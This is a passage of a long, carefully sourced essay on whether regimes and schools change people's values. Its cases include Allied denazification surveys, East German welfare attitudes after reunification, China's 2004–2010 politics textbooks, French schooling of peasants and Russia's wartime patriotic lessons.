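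The Allies also tried to change what people read and heard. They closed the schools, withdrew Nazi textbooks and at first reprinted some from before 1933. In the Soviet zone, large numbers of hastily trained new teachers replaced those with Nazi records. Newspapers needed an Allied licence. The Americans opened libraries, ran youth clubs and made some Germans watch films about the concentration camps.

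Some of the re-education effort, such as the youth clubs, was small compared with the Hitler Youth. In March 1947 American interviewers questioned 1,021 young people aged 10 to 18 in four cities. About 45 per cent had never heard of the American programme, and 11 per cent had taken part. The most common reason for going was to get sweets and food.

### What Germans told American interviewers

The American military government surveyed its zone from late 1945 until 1949, usually questioning about 3,000 people at a time. It asked whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)* records that 53 per cent chose "a good idea badly carried out" in November 1945, 42 per cent in July 1946 and 55 per cent in August 1947. Among people under 30, who had spent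 much of their youth under the Nazis, 68 per cent chose it in August 1947.

The question is ambiguous, because someone could approve of the "idea" while thinking of full employment and motorways. Other questions were more direct. In December 1946 the surveyors used eight questions to sort people by prejudice, and classed 18 per cent as intense anti-Semites, 21 per cent as anti-Semites and another 22 per cent as racists. Merritt and Merritt reviewed all the surveys and put the share of unreconstructed Nazis at 15 to 18 per cent of adults, an estimate they call impressionistic. They point out that nobody had asked Americans or French people the same questions, and that some of them might have given similar answers.

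Germans had reason to tell an occupying army what it wanted to hear, so these figures may be too low. *The support of Germans for extermination of Poles and Jews*, published in the Polish magazine Do Rzeczy, describes a 1948 experiment in Berlin that compared American surveys with surveys run by a German agency. It reports an average difference of 11 per cent, with the smallest gap on questions about National Socialism. Fear of the Americans therefore probably didn't distort those answers much.

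Many people supported denazification in principle but disliked the way it worked. In January 1949 two-thirds of people in the American zone still thought it important to hold those who had furthered National Socialism to account. But the share satisfied with how the authorities were carrying out denazification had fallen from about half in the first winter to about a sixth. Critics usually complained that the tribunals treated minor party members too harshly compared with major ones. Capoccia and Pop-Eleches report that by November 1953 only 5 per cent of West Germans gave a clearly positive verdict, while 40 per cent called denazification either unnecessary and badly done or mere bullying.

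Interest in politics hardly changed during the occupation. About two-thirds of people in the zone preferred to leave politics to others in both 1947 and 1949. Merritt and Merritt conclude that Germans went along with the removal of Nazi leaders and symbols but did not take up most of the democratic habits the occupiers encouraged.

### Comparing the occupation zones

The four powers ran denazification differently, and they had drawn the borders of their zones for military and logistical reasons, without asking the Germans. This comes close to a natural experiment. Voigtländer and Voth's 2012 paper used the 1996 and 2006 surveys to compare the former zones:

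| Former zone | Committed anti-Semites | Approach to denazification |
|---|---|---|
| American | 6.7% | Broad and punitive, then abandoned to German tribunals |
| French | 7.6% (few towns) | Wide but mostly mild |
| British | 3.9% | Limited, aimed at powerful Nazis |
| Soviet | 3.0% | Tough on senior officials, lenient to those who joined the Communists |

The order of the zones stayed the same when the researchers allowed for how each town had voted between 1890 and 1933. The British side was also less anti-Semitic within 100 kilometres of its border with the American zone. The researchers argue that the Americans caused resentment by punishing ordinary members while bigger offenders got away, which would be a case of backlash.

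But the zones also differed in other ways. The British had Hamburg and the industrial Ruhr, while the Americans had most of rural Bavaria. In the later surveys, 10 per cent of people in Hamburg rejected equal rights for Jews, compared with 48 per cent in Lower Bavaria. A port city and a farming region would probably have differed whoever had occupied them. The border comparison reduces this problem but does not remove it. East Germany is even harder to interpret, because forty years of communist rule followed the Soviet occupation. The two economists' 2015 article does not repeat the comparison.

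A second set of studies looks at support for democracy. Capoccia and Pop-Eleches compared West German surveys from 1953, 1955 and 1957 with how many people the tribunals in each federal state had punished harshly or lightly. Opposition to a one-party state was weaker where harsh punishment had been more common, and stronger where light punishment had been more common. The link was clearest among people who followed the news and had many acquaintances, who were more likely to have heard about the verdicts. It is plausible that harsh punishment weakened support for democracy, since many Germans thought the accused had only followed orders. But West Germany had only about ten states, so a few of them could account for the result.

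The same two political scientists had reached a different conclusion in an earlier conference paper, *Lustration and Political Attitudes* (2014). They found that the tougher American approach reduced support for nationalist parties and for a one-party regime, but also lowered turnout and did not lead people to rethink the Nazi past. The earlier paper compared whole zones and the later one compared rates of punishment, so both could be right about what they measured. But because the result changed direction with the method, the two papers are weak evidence that denazification either helped or harmed democracy.

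### Defeat, prosperity and new generations

Historians long considered the occupation of West Germany an unqualified success, but *The Democratization Paradox* (2026) notes that later scholars have been more critical of denazification. West Germany did become a stable democracy, though the Allied programme was only one of several possible causes.

Defeat ended Nazism as a political force. It took away the party's schools, newspapers and police, and discredited a leader who had promised victory. But defeat and two years of occupation did not persuade most people in the American zone that National Socialism had been a bad idea.

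West Germans became more supportive of democracy during the 1950s. In polls by the Allensbach institute, the share who thought it better for a country to have several parties rose from 53 per cent in 1950 to 76 per cent in 1956. Most of the adults were the same people in both years, so the replacement of generations cannot explain the rise. But incomes were rising fast, and people seem to have valued their new prosperity before they valued democracy. When the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed West Germans in 1959, 33 per cent were proud of the economy and only 7 per cent of their political institutions.

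The new state also granted amnesties to most former Nazis and kept many in office. In Bavaria in 1951, 94 per cent of judges and prosecutors had been Nazis. *Regime Change* argues that strong institutions, together with moral ambiguity about the Nazi past, helped the new democracy win support. People could accept the new system without admitting that they had been wrong. This was probably easier for them, but it left many old convictions unchallenged.

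Anti-Semitism faded much more slowly. American surveyors classed almost 40 per cent of people as anti-Semites in 1946. German surveys found about a third in the early 1950s and similar shares into the 1970s, and in 1989 one West German survey found that 14 per cent held strongly negative views. The surveys used different questions, so their figures are only roughly comparable. But if many people had changed their minds in the late 1940s, the figures should have dropped sharply early on, and they didn't. The slow decline fits better with younger generations replacing older ones, as does the finding that only about 3 per cent of people born after 1950 were committed anti-Semites.

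If so, re-education did more for children who had nothing to unlearn than for adults who did. The Allies deserve some credit for removing the Nazi curriculum and making open anti-Semitism unacceptable. Germans did much of the later work themselves. Public concern about Nazi crimes grew in the 1960s after the trial of Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem and the Auschwitz trial in Frankfurt, and the student protests of 1968 added to it.

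Anti-Semitism has not disappeared everywhere as younger generations have replaced those schooled under the Nazis. Voigtländer and Voth found that in towns where the 1930s generation was especially extreme, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were also more anti-Semitic than the town's voting record before 1914 would predict. Parents may have passed on what they had learned as children, though these towns may also have had prejudices that the old election results did not reflect.

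## What was left of communist values after the regimes fell?

East Germany's communist government had about forty years to shape its people, far longer than the Nazis had, before the state dissolved in 1990. Researchers have since asked the same East Germans the same questions several times, so they can see whether and how fast their views changed.

### Why researchers keep returning to Germany

Russia and France differ in so many ways that a gap between their citizens' values is weak evidence of communism's effect. Germany offers a closer comparison, because its people did not choose how the Allies divided them. The East then had a planned economy and the West a market economy, and in October 1990 the East adopted West Germany's political and economic system. The argument for treating Germany as a natural experiment is that if the two populations were alike in 1945 and have lived under the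 same rules since 1990, any difference between their values should come from the years in between.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, reasoned that decades under an intrusive state could have either turned East Germans against state help altogether or convinced them that they couldn't do without it.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, the old, families, and people who need care. The five possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted the two answers that gave the state the most responsibility as pro-state. They classed anyone who had lived in East Germany before reunification as East German, including people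 who had since moved west.

In 1997 East Germans were more likely than West Germans to give pro-state answers about what a state owes its citizens, which is a matter of values. The gap was 14.5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the question, after allowing for income, age, education and occupation, so there was no general backlash against communist values.

Self-interest accounted for about a quarter of the gap, since the East was poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), which summarises an earlier draft, gives the share as about a third.

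### When will the gap close?

By 2002 the gap had shrunk by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln assumed it would keep shrinking at the same yearly rate and calculated that it would vanish 20 to 40 years after reunification. They kept this forecast of one to two generations in the published version, *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007).

Panel members answered the question again in 2017, and by then the forecast looked too optimistic. The newer estimates of the 1997 gap, 14.8 to 17.8 points, are similar to the earlier ones. The gap narrowed quickly until 2002 and slowly after that.

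The gap on financial security in illness was about 18 points in 1997, 11.3 in 2002 and 9.8 in 2017. It shrank by about 1.3 points a year in the first five years, a rate that would have closed it by about 2011, but by only 0.1 points a year over the next fifteen. At the slower rate, the last 9.8 points would take another 98 years to close, until 2115. The same calculation gives closing dates of 2025 for unemployment, 2161 for old age and 2225 for people who need care. It gives no date for families because that gap had stopped shrinking.

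The 2225 date is too uncertain to treat as a prediction. The method divides the remaining gap by the yearly change, so when the change is close to zero, a tiny error in it moves the date by decades or centuries. If the illness gap had shrunk by 3 points after 2002, the method would give 49 years. If it had shrunk by half a point, the method would give nearly 300. For every item except unemployment, the change after 2002 was too small to distinguish from no change. The method also assumes a constant rate of change, which the 2017 survey had just contradicted.

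The slowdown probably occurred because most East Germans who would ever change their minds on this had done so by 2002. Between 1997 and 2002, about two-thirds of the convergence came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest came from younger people replacing older ones. After 2002, it came mostly from replacement. In the full sample, the gap in views on unemployment fell by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017, but among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, it fell by only half a point.

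The gap between East and West Germans narrowed partly because West Germans became more pro-state on all five survey items between 1997 and 2017. The smaller gap therefore does not mean that East Germans had given up their view. By 2017, 74 per cent of East Germans and 69 per cent of West Germans thought the state should provide for the unemployed.

### Children born after the Wall fell

The 2017 survey also included people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived under communism. Those with at least one parent from East Germany were more likely to want the state to provide for families and old people. The differences on the other three items were in the same direction but too small to be sure of.

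Being born in an eastern state made no measurable difference once parents' origins were taken into account, so the view seems to have come from home, without official help, rather than from schools or neighbours. Parents' answers also predicted their children's in both eastern and western families. But the sample had fewer than 900 people, and the comparison did not account for how well off the families were, so the view may partly reflect growing up with less money.

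### Lessons or habit?

East German schools taught that society shapes people's lives more than individual effort does. The lesson seems to have had some effect, since in 1999 East Germans were 11 points more likely than West Germans to agree that social conditions determined their possibilities in life. But comparing East and West Germans who shared this belief only slightly narrowed the gap in their support for a strong state, so the belief probably doesn't explain most of that gap. One vague survey question can't capture forty years of teaching, but the result suggests that many East Germans wanted state provision simply because they were used to it.

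The pattern by age is also evidence against schooling as the explanation. Among people born after 1975, East Germans were only 3 to 11 points more pro-state than West Germans of the same age. Among those born in 1930 or earlier, the gap was 21 to 49 points. Most of this older group had finished school before the communists took over, but they had spent their working lives in a state that provided jobs and pensions, and had heard its propaganda as adults. Many had little but a state pension to live on in 1997, which may be why the gap in this group was widest on the question about old age.

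People who had opposed the regime held much the same view. In 2018 the panel asked East Germans about their lives before 1990. Those who said they had joined the demonstrations or opposition movements of 1989–90 had been more pro-state than West Germans on four of the five items in 1997. Their answers relied on memories almost thirty years old, and some may have overstated their involvement. Still, it seems that people could reject the party and still expect the state to look after them.

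### Were the two Germanies ever alike?

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, argue that the natural experiment is flawed because the border separated regions with different histories. The Allies agreed on the border in 1944 and followed existing state and provincial boundaries. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had pointed out that average incomes were similar on both sides before the division, but Becker and colleagues examined county-level data and found large differences in other things.

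| Before the division | Future West | Future East |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the labour force, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Women in non-domestic jobs, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% |
| Communions taken per 100 Protestants, 1900–1910 | 55.4 | 39.1 |

The last row also shows that many Protestants in what became East Germany had stopped going to communion before the First World War, so the communists' success against religion there was smaller than it appears.

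The second objection is that migration widened the gap between East and West. About a fifth of the East's population moved to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. These migrants were better educated than the West Germans they joined, and in later surveys they wanted a smaller role for the state than other West Germans did. Their departure therefore removed sceptics from the East and added them to the West.

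Defenders of the comparison reply that the gap is larger among people who lived under communism for longer. They argue that a difference inherited from the 1920s would not grow with each extra year under the regime. But those people are also generally older, which might explain the pattern. Anyone who left before 1961 belonged to the older generations, so selective departure would produce the widest gap among the old. People who grew up before 1945 are the most likely to have kept earlier regional differences.

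The reply's other argument is stronger. Between 1997 and 2002, the same individuals moved closer together on most of the items. If East Germans had merely inherited a fixed regional outlook, they should not have started to lose it within twelve years of joining the West. Becker and colleagues accept that communism had some lasting effect on political preferences, but they argue that studies comparing only East with West probably overstate it. The evidence seems to support them.

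### The same question in other countries

Germany is a single, unusual case. In *Communism's Shadow*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2017) found that people in post-communist countries were on average less supportive of democracy and markets, and more supportive of state welfare, than people in the rest of the world.

That could have been a reaction to the 1990s, when many of these economies collapsed. People anywhere might want more welfare in such conditions. So Pop-Eleches and Tucker also checked whether people who had spent longer under communism held these views more strongly. Older people have usually spent longer under it, which again makes it hard to separate age from cohort. Their earlier article, *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes* (2014), offers a partial solution. They count years under communism from age six. In 1990 a Pole of 55 and a Pole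 of 75 had both lived through about 45 years of it. A Russian of 75 had lived through nearly 70, because the communists took power there a generation earlier. Because age and exposure don't always rise together, a statistical model can estimate their effects separately, provided that growing older affects Poles and Russians in much the same way.

In an article for Good Authority, a politics website, they report that each additional year under communism was associated with more support for state welfare and less for democracy. These attitudes were fairly uniform across countries, including those where the economy had held up relatively well. In *The effects of living through communism* (2018), an interview with ZOiS, a Berlin research centre, Pop-Eleches takes this as a sign that communism itself mattered more than the upheaval after it.

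Years spent under communism as an adult had more effect than years spent under it as a child. This fits the German age pattern and counts against the view that indoctrination happens mainly in classrooms. Teaching may still have played a part, because adults sat through party meetings and read party newspapers. But they also depended on the state for their jobs and often their homes, and the surveys can't separate the effect of that dependence from the effect of teaching.

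Rival teaching may have weakened communism's influence on people's values. *Communist Legacies and Left-Authoritarianism* (2019), which covers 88 countries, found that living under communism made people more likely to both place themselves on the left and have little enthusiasm for democracy. The effect was weaker among those who attended religious services, especially Catholic ones. Regular churchgoers heard a different message every week, but they may also have been people the party would never have persuaded.

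The exception was gender equality, which communist governments had promoted loudly for decades. People in post-communist countries supported it no more than people elsewhere, and if anything slightly less. Those who had lived under communism as teenagers did support it more, but living under it as an adult had the opposite effect. Tucker suggests that pupils saw at school the equality the regimes promoted, while adults saw much less of it. Girls got an education and women got jobs, but men kept nearly all the political power and family life stayed traditional. The explanation is plausible, though Pop-Eleches and Tucker came up with it after seeing the results.

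East Germany doesn't fit the exception. Becker and colleagues cite research in which East Germans hold more egalitarian views of men's and women's roles than West Germans, with no sign of convergence. However, West Germany is not a neutral baseline, because its policies discouraged mothers from working full-time. Even before communist rule, more women worked outside the home in the future East than in the future West.

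### One more year of East German school

The regression kink study of East German schooling uses differences in how long people born in different years attended East German schools. Everyone born in the East between 1945 and 1971 spent about twelve years in them, since even those born in 1971 were 18 when the Wall fell in 1989. People born in 1972 had one year less, those born in 1973 two years less, and so on.

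Views may drift from one birth year to the next for many reasons, but if schooling made no difference, that drift should continue at the same pace after 1971. Suppose support for capitalism rises by 1 point with each birth year up to 1971 and by 6 points with each birth year after it. The yearly rise grows by 5 points just when each new birth year starts to get one year less of school than the one before, so a year of school appears to have lowered support by 5 points.

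The actual effects were about that size. An East German youth research institute surveyed about 5,000 people in 1989 and 1990. One more year of school moved both men's and women's answers about capitalism and reunification roughly 4 to 7 points towards the regime's position. Multiplying this by twelve would overstate the effect of twelve years of school, because the final years included the most ideology, including compulsory civics (*Staatsbürgerkunde*).

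The survey took place before anyone had attended a reformed school, so having less East German teaching did not mean having more of the western kind. But in 1989 the bend fell at about 18, when people leave school, so anything else that changes at that age, such as starting a job, could have helped to produce it.

Surveys from 2016 to 2019 avoid that problem, since people born around 1971 were by then in their forties. Among men, the effect had lasted. Those with more East German schooling were less satisfied with the market economy, less willing to call East Germany a dictatorship, and more likely to support Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party. Among women, the estimates were close to zero. West Germans of either sex showed no bend at the 1971 birth year, so a nationwide change can't easily explain the result. But in these later surveys, people with less East German schooling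 also had more schooling after reunification, and either could be responsible for the differences among men.

Nobody knows why men and women diverged. Compulsory military service seems an unlikely cause, because men and women gave similar answers in 1989 and 1990, after the older men had reached conscription age. Differences in later employment and income do not explain it either. Younger East German women did better than men in the reformed schools, so they may have adapted more readily to the new system. The difference itself is a little uncertain, because on the dictatorship question it could be due to chance.

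### Was this what the rulers had wanted?

East Germany's leaders wanted citizens who were loyal to the party and to socialism. In the first free election, in March 1990, the renamed ruling party won about 16 per cent of the vote. The broader wish for a protective state, the part of the doctrine from which people had most to gain, survived much better. Levada found the same in his surveys in the Soviet Union.

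Doubts about democracy, which communist governments had encouraged, also lasted, but the doubters did not necessarily stay on the left. In eastern Germany, AfD voters support a nationalist party that the old regime would have banned. Pop-Eleches and Tucker note that the parties that weakened democratic institutions in Poland and Hungary were strongly anti-communist, although they promised more generous economic policies than their main rivals. Among younger voters in these countries, scepticism about democracy seems to be outlasting left-wing views.

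The regimes had also wanted people to put the group before themselves. The evidence is mixed but mostly suggests that they failed. East Germans are less willing than West Germans to excuse tax evasion, according to research that Becker and colleagues review, and this difference does not seem to be fading quickly. But East Germans are also less trusting of other people. *Still different after all these years* (Brosig-Koch, Helbach and colleagues, 2011) tested solidarity with laboratory games in which players could share their winnings with others who had won nothing. East Germans consistently showed less solidarity than West Germans, and the gap had not narrowed in twenty years.

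The players were students in Magdeburg, in the East, and Essen, in the West, who took part in 1995 or 2009. Most of the 2009 group would have been small children when East Germany dissolved, so its schools are very unlikely to have taught them to behave this way. West Germans studying in Magdeburg also played somewhat like the East Germans there. Perhaps West Germans who already behaved this way were more willing to move east. But if they instead adapted to the students around them, what looks like a communist legacy may partly be a local habit that newcomers can pick up within a few years.

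## Can schools change values on their own?

The studies of Nazi and East German schools could not fully separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of everything else that shaped the pupils. To do that, researchers need a government that rewrites the lessons and changes nothing else in pupils' lives. China's government came close between 2004 and 2010.

### China's new politics textbooks

In 2004 the first Chinese provinces introduced new politics textbooks in senior high schools, which pupils enter at about 15. The government said openly that it wanted the new curriculum to shape pupils' values. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. Pupils read about voting for village heads and people's congresses, but they also read that political participation becomes disorderly without the Communist Party's leadership. In the new economics chapters,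 they read that unrestrained markets cause waste, instability and widening income gaps.

Four provinces switched to the new textbooks in 2004, and all the others except Shanghai followed by 2010. Only pupils just entering high school got the new books. Those a year ahead kept the old ones and took a university entrance exam based on them, so pupils of almost the same age in the same province studied different material.

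In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used this gap to estimate the textbooks' effect. In spring 2013 they surveyed 1,954 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. About 94 per cent identified the textbook cover expected for their province and year of entry, so the reform had reached classrooms on schedule.

The method compares changes, because provinces differ from one another and so do year groups. Suppose trust in officials rises by 2 points from one year group to the next in provinces that kept the same books, and by 5 points in provinces that switched between those years. The method attributes the extra 3 points to the new books.

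In the table, a positive number means that students moved in the direction the government wanted.

| Subject of the questions | Effect of the new books (standard deviations) | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 | Yes |
| How democratic China is | +0.21 | Yes |
| Doubts about free markets | +0.19 | Yes |
| Officials' honesty and public spirit | +0.16 | Yes |
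| Doubts about ordinary people's political judgement | +0.16 | Borderline |
| Political activity, such as voting | +0.08 | No |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | +0.07 | No |
| Seeing ethnic minorities as fellow Chinese | +0.06 | No |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | No |

Students who had used the new books were also less likely to have bought shares, which fits their greater doubts about markets. The environmental lessons may have failed because pupils thought protecting nature would slow the economic growth that the government also wanted.

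### How big is a fifth of a standard deviation?

In one question, students rated how democratic China was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer was 5.2, and the new books raised it by about a quarter of a point. That rise is about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to above 56 per cent of it.

The figure of 0.21 in the table combines this question with one about whether ordinary people can influence village elections. The researchers' VoxEU column on an earlier draft gives a slightly larger effect, about 25 per cent of a standard deviation, compared with only 10 per cent for having parents in the Communist Party. The textbooks for a single school subject therefore seem to have mattered more than parents' party membership. But many people join the Party for their careers, so membership is a poor guide to what parents teach at home.

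These estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. The books changed province by province, and 29 provinces is a small number. When Cantoni and colleagues allowed for likely similarities among students from the same province across year groups, the result for trust in officials became only borderline significant. When they let each province follow its own trend over time, the effect on how democratic students thought China was fell by almost half and could have been due to chance, but the effects on trust and on doubts about markets stayed about the same size.

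The sample was unusual too. Only 18.6 per cent of the university's undergraduates answered the online survey. The researchers later gave a paper version to 347 students who had ignored it, and the effects went in the same direction for eight of the twelve outcomes. Peking University students are among the best in the country at learning what their textbooks contain, which could make the effect larger than elsewhere, but they also have a reputation for criticising the government, which could make it smaller.

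Some students may have given safe answers, as many Chinese respondents do when asked directly about the government. This would distort the measured effect of the new textbooks only if the books had taught students which answers were safe. Cantoni and colleagues found some evidence against that. The effect was no larger among cautious students than among bold ones, and 65 per cent of all students were willing to rate their trust in local government at 3 or below out of 5.

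### Values, or beliefs about the government?

Most of the views that changed were factual beliefs about how China works, such as whether officials take bribes, whether they deserve trust and how democratic the country is. Some of what the new textbooks taught was accurate. Students who had used them were about 8 percentage points more likely to know that villagers elect their village heads, and someone who learns this may reasonably decide that China is more democratic than they had thought. Students may also have adopted the textbooks' definition of democracy, which allows for one-party rule.

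Two questions about village elections separate belief from value fairly well. Students with the new books were clearly more doubtful that ordinary people can judge who would make a better village head, but their answers barely changed on whether ordinary people should, in theory, have a say in who gets the job. The new books may have lowered students' opinion of voters' judgment without changing their views on voters' right to a say.

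The scepticism about markets is closer to a value, but the evidence for it comes from a single question. National identity and concern for nature, the clearest values on the list, did not measurably change.

The students had left high school about one to four years before the survey, so the effects outlasted the exam. Nobody has published a comparable survey of the same students in middle age, and the Party still governs China, so it is unknown whether the effects last that long or would survive the end of Party rule. The study also compares one set of Party-approved textbooks with another, so it can't show how different the students would have been without any official political teaching.

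Diwan and Vartanova (2020), in *Does Education Indoctrinate?*, looked for longer-lasting effects in surveys from 96 countries. They separated the regime people live under now from the one they were educated under. Higher education raised voting by at least 45 per cent more among people who had studied in a democracy than among those who had studied in an autocracy. This suggests that political habits from school can last, but democracies and autocracies differ in far more than what their schools teach.

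### Taking lessons away

Poland, by contrast, removed political indoctrination from its schools in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, and left the rest of the curriculum as it was. In *Long-lasting effects of indoctrination in school*, Costa-Font, García Hombrados and Nicińska (2024) compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. These children were nearly the same age but started a year apart, so those who started earlier had slightly more of the old lessons.

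People with less indoctrination were more likely to finish secondary school and university, and about fifty years later they were more likely to be in the labour force. The old lessons may have discouraged ambition, or pupils may have done better once they had more time for useful subjects. The Polish case is good evidence that political lessons can do lasting harm, but it is little evidence of whether pupils believed them, because these outcomes are not values.

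West German states provide a better test of private belief. At different times from the 1970s onwards, they stopped requiring pupils to attend religious education and let them choose ethics classes instead. The economists Benjamin Arold, Ludger Woessmann and Larissa Zierow compared adults in each state who had been at school before the change with those who had been at school after it. *The Long Reach of Religious Education*, a summary of their study, reports that pupils affected by the reform were less religious as adults by 7 per cent of a standard deviation. The share who called themselves religious fell by 2.9 percentage points. Those affected also prayed less, went to church less and were less likely to belong to a church.

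The effect is small but unusually believable, because people in a democracy had little reason to hide their faith from an interviewer and the difference was still there years after school. Compulsory religion lessons had evidently made some people religious who would not otherwise have been. The reform did not measurably change trust, volunteering, willingness to return favours or satisfaction with democracy. Ethics classes taught some of the same moral lessons, so these pupils still received moral teaching.

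Earnings rose by 5.3 per cent, which is hard to explain through religion alone. If the whole gain came from weaker faith, becoming less religious by one standard deviation would have to raise earnings by about 75 per cent. The reform probably affected pupils in some other way too, or the estimate is too high.

### Political training for conscripts

Armies can teach far more intensively than schools. East Germany introduced conscription in 1962, and its conscripts received an estimated 600 to 1,000 hours of political education in 18 months, or roughly 8 to 13 hours a week. Alexander De Juan, Felix Haass and Jan Pierskalla used more than 370,000 personnel files on state officials to compare age groups that had to serve with those that had been too old, and they describe the results in The Loop.

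The former conscripts looked like a success because they rose higher in the state hierarchy and joined more official organisations, such as the German-Soviet friendship society. But they were less likely than other members to take on unpaid jobs in these organisations, such as treasurer, and they became less active once they had reached senior posts. Officials who had served in the army expressed stronger socialist convictions than other officials in surveys before 1989, but weaker ones afterwards.

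De Juan and his colleagues take all this as evidence of faked loyalty. The unpaid jobs are the most persuasive evidence, because a careerist gains little from keeping a club's accounts. The surveys are more ambiguous, since some former conscripts may have believed in socialism until the state collapsed and then turned against it, perhaps feeling deceived. Either way, the training did not produce lasting conviction.

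These men were also adults, and officials had careers to protect. Nineteenth-century French schools started with six-year-olds and taught them something useful.

### How schools made peasants French

In *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), the historian Eugen Weber described a countryside where many people hardly thought of themselves as French. According to an official inquiry in 1863, people in 8,381 of France's 37,510 communes, about a quarter of the population, spoke no French. They spoke Breton, Basque, Occitan or another local language, and their loyalties were often to a village or region.

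French laws of 1881 and 1882 made primary school free and compulsory. Teachers taught in French, and many punished children for speaking anything else. Commonly, a child caught speaking Breton had to carry a wooden token until another child was caught. Whoever held it at the end of the day stayed behind or did chores. History and geography lessons presented France as a single country with a shared past. A popular reading book, *Le Tour de la France par deux enfants* (1877), followed two orphans from Lorraine across the country and described the crafts and heroes of each region. It had sold about six million copies by 1901.

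By the First World War nearly all young people could speak French. National loyalty is harder to measure, but in 1914 the army had feared that up to 13 per cent of men would ignore the call-up, and only about 1.5 per cent did. Evaders faced punishment and Germany was invading, so schooling was not the only cause. Still, people whose grandparents had hidden from recruiters now mostly accepted that they owed France military service, which is a change in values.

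France is the strongest success in this section because the change reached most of the population, passed to later generations and survived several changes of regime. But the schools did not achieve it alone. Weber gave much of the credit to roads, railways and military service, which brought villagers into contact with other French people and gave them reasons to learn French. Knowing the language also helped them get jobs in the post office, the railways and the schools. Peter Sahlins showed in *Boundaries* (1989) that villagers on the Pyrenean border had called themselves French or Spanish long before compulsory schooling, often because it helped them in local quarrels.

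Schools depended heavily on parents to spread French in Brittany. After two generations of compulsory lessons in French, many families in western Brittany still spoke Breton at home. Most kept passing it on until around the middle of the twentieth century, when parents decided that it would hold their children back.

A later case, in Catalonia, has been tested statistically. A 1983 law made Catalan a language of instruction in the region's schools, after decades in which Franco's dictatorship had kept it out. In 2013, Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella found that people who had been taught in Catalan for more years were more likely to say they felt more Catalan than Spanish. This was true even of people whose parents did not come from Catalonia, so the view can't simply have come from home. But as Cantoni and colleagues point out, the language and content of lessons changed together, at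 a time of wider political change, so the study cannot isolate the effect of either.

Schools have not created national loyalty everywhere. When Prussia made Polish children learn religion in German, thousands went on strike. Their families and parishes already taught them to be Polish, whereas few Breton or Occitan parents taught a rival national identity. This may also help explain why China's new textbooks did not measurably change national identity. French village schools were often the first to tell children that they belonged to a nation, but Chinese pupils had heard about theirs since they were small, and the new textbooks added only a little.

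### Russia's patriotic lessons

Russia now runs one of the largest programmes of this kind. Since September 2022 its schools have begun the week with the flag, the national anthem and a lesson called "Conversations about Important Things". SWP's *Military-Patriotic Education in Russia* (2025) describes ministry materials that give teachers questions for the class and the "correct" answers. Many topics sound harmless, such as geography, public holidays and volunteering, but the wider message is that Russia has always had to defend itself against outside enemies, above all the West, and that individuals should put the community first.

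Other lessons are more openly military. Older pupils learn about drones and how to handle small arms, and the history course covers the invasion of Ukraine. In September 2026 the education minister said that pupils would also watch short films during the weekly lessons. The Moscow Times' Russian service reports that there are 83 films, some about soldiers fighting in Ukraine and others about poets and the Second World War.

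The government also tried out patriotic lessons in some preschools in 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russian Preschools to Roll Out Patriotic Lessons This Fall* (2026) describes plans to extend them to every preschool under the name "Kind Games". Children aged three to five would see a map of Russia that includes the occupied parts of Ukraine and learn about protecting the motherland. In some pilot preschools, staff dressed children in uniforms, gave them toy weapons and put bandages on them. Internazionale's *La Russia sta trasformando le scuole in macchine della propaganda* (2026), a translation from The Economist, reports that patriotic education began in preschools on 1 September.

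### What happens in the classroom

Re: Russia's *The School of Military Putinism* (2025) explains that the "Conversations" are formally an extracurricular activity, which pupils should be free to choose, and that no law requires them. In practice, the ministry presses regional officials, who press head teachers, and local authorities can dismiss head teachers without giving a reason. Some parents who kept their children away have faced threats of legal penalties.

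Some teachers welcome the lessons. A man from the Sverdlovsk region told the researchers he was glad to see patriotic education become compulsory, because he had watched the best pupils dream only of leaving Russia. Others do as little as they can. *Putin doesn't need Russians to believe in his war* (Averre, 2026) describes teachers in St Petersburg who chose war posters that matched the wallpaper, and teachers in Perm who used the time for extra maths. Pupils at one school called some of the patriotic events "nap time".

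Most schools are probably not like this. SWP thinks most children probably attend without anyone seriously questioning the content. A fifth-grader in Moscow told The Insider that the war came up in almost every lesson and that her teacher insisted Ukrainians were very bad people. Teachers who objected most strongly may already have lost their jobs or resigned, so those who remain are probably more compliant than teachers were in 2022.

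Open refusal is dangerous. According to Amnesty International (2026), the authorities tell schools to monitor pupils and staff, keep files on their opinions and report unwanted behaviour. Averre describes the case of a 12-year-old who drew missiles flying at Ukraine and wrote "no to war" on the picture. Her school reported her, security officers questioned her, and a court later imprisoned her father for his own online comments. Children who hear about such cases learn what not to say, regardless of what the weekly lesson covers.

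### Why nobody can yet measure the effect

Plenty of figures show how much patriotic teaching goes on. Cedar, an independent think tank, analysed nearly 103 million social media posts by Russian educational institutions. It estimates that at least 26,000 schools, almost two-thirds of the total, have taken part in war propaganda, and that reports of war-related activities quadrupled between 2022 and 2025. But schools are required to keep official social media accounts, and a teacher in Kirov told Cedar that the activities were mostly for show, done so that the school could post a photo. We can't tell from the posts what the children thought.

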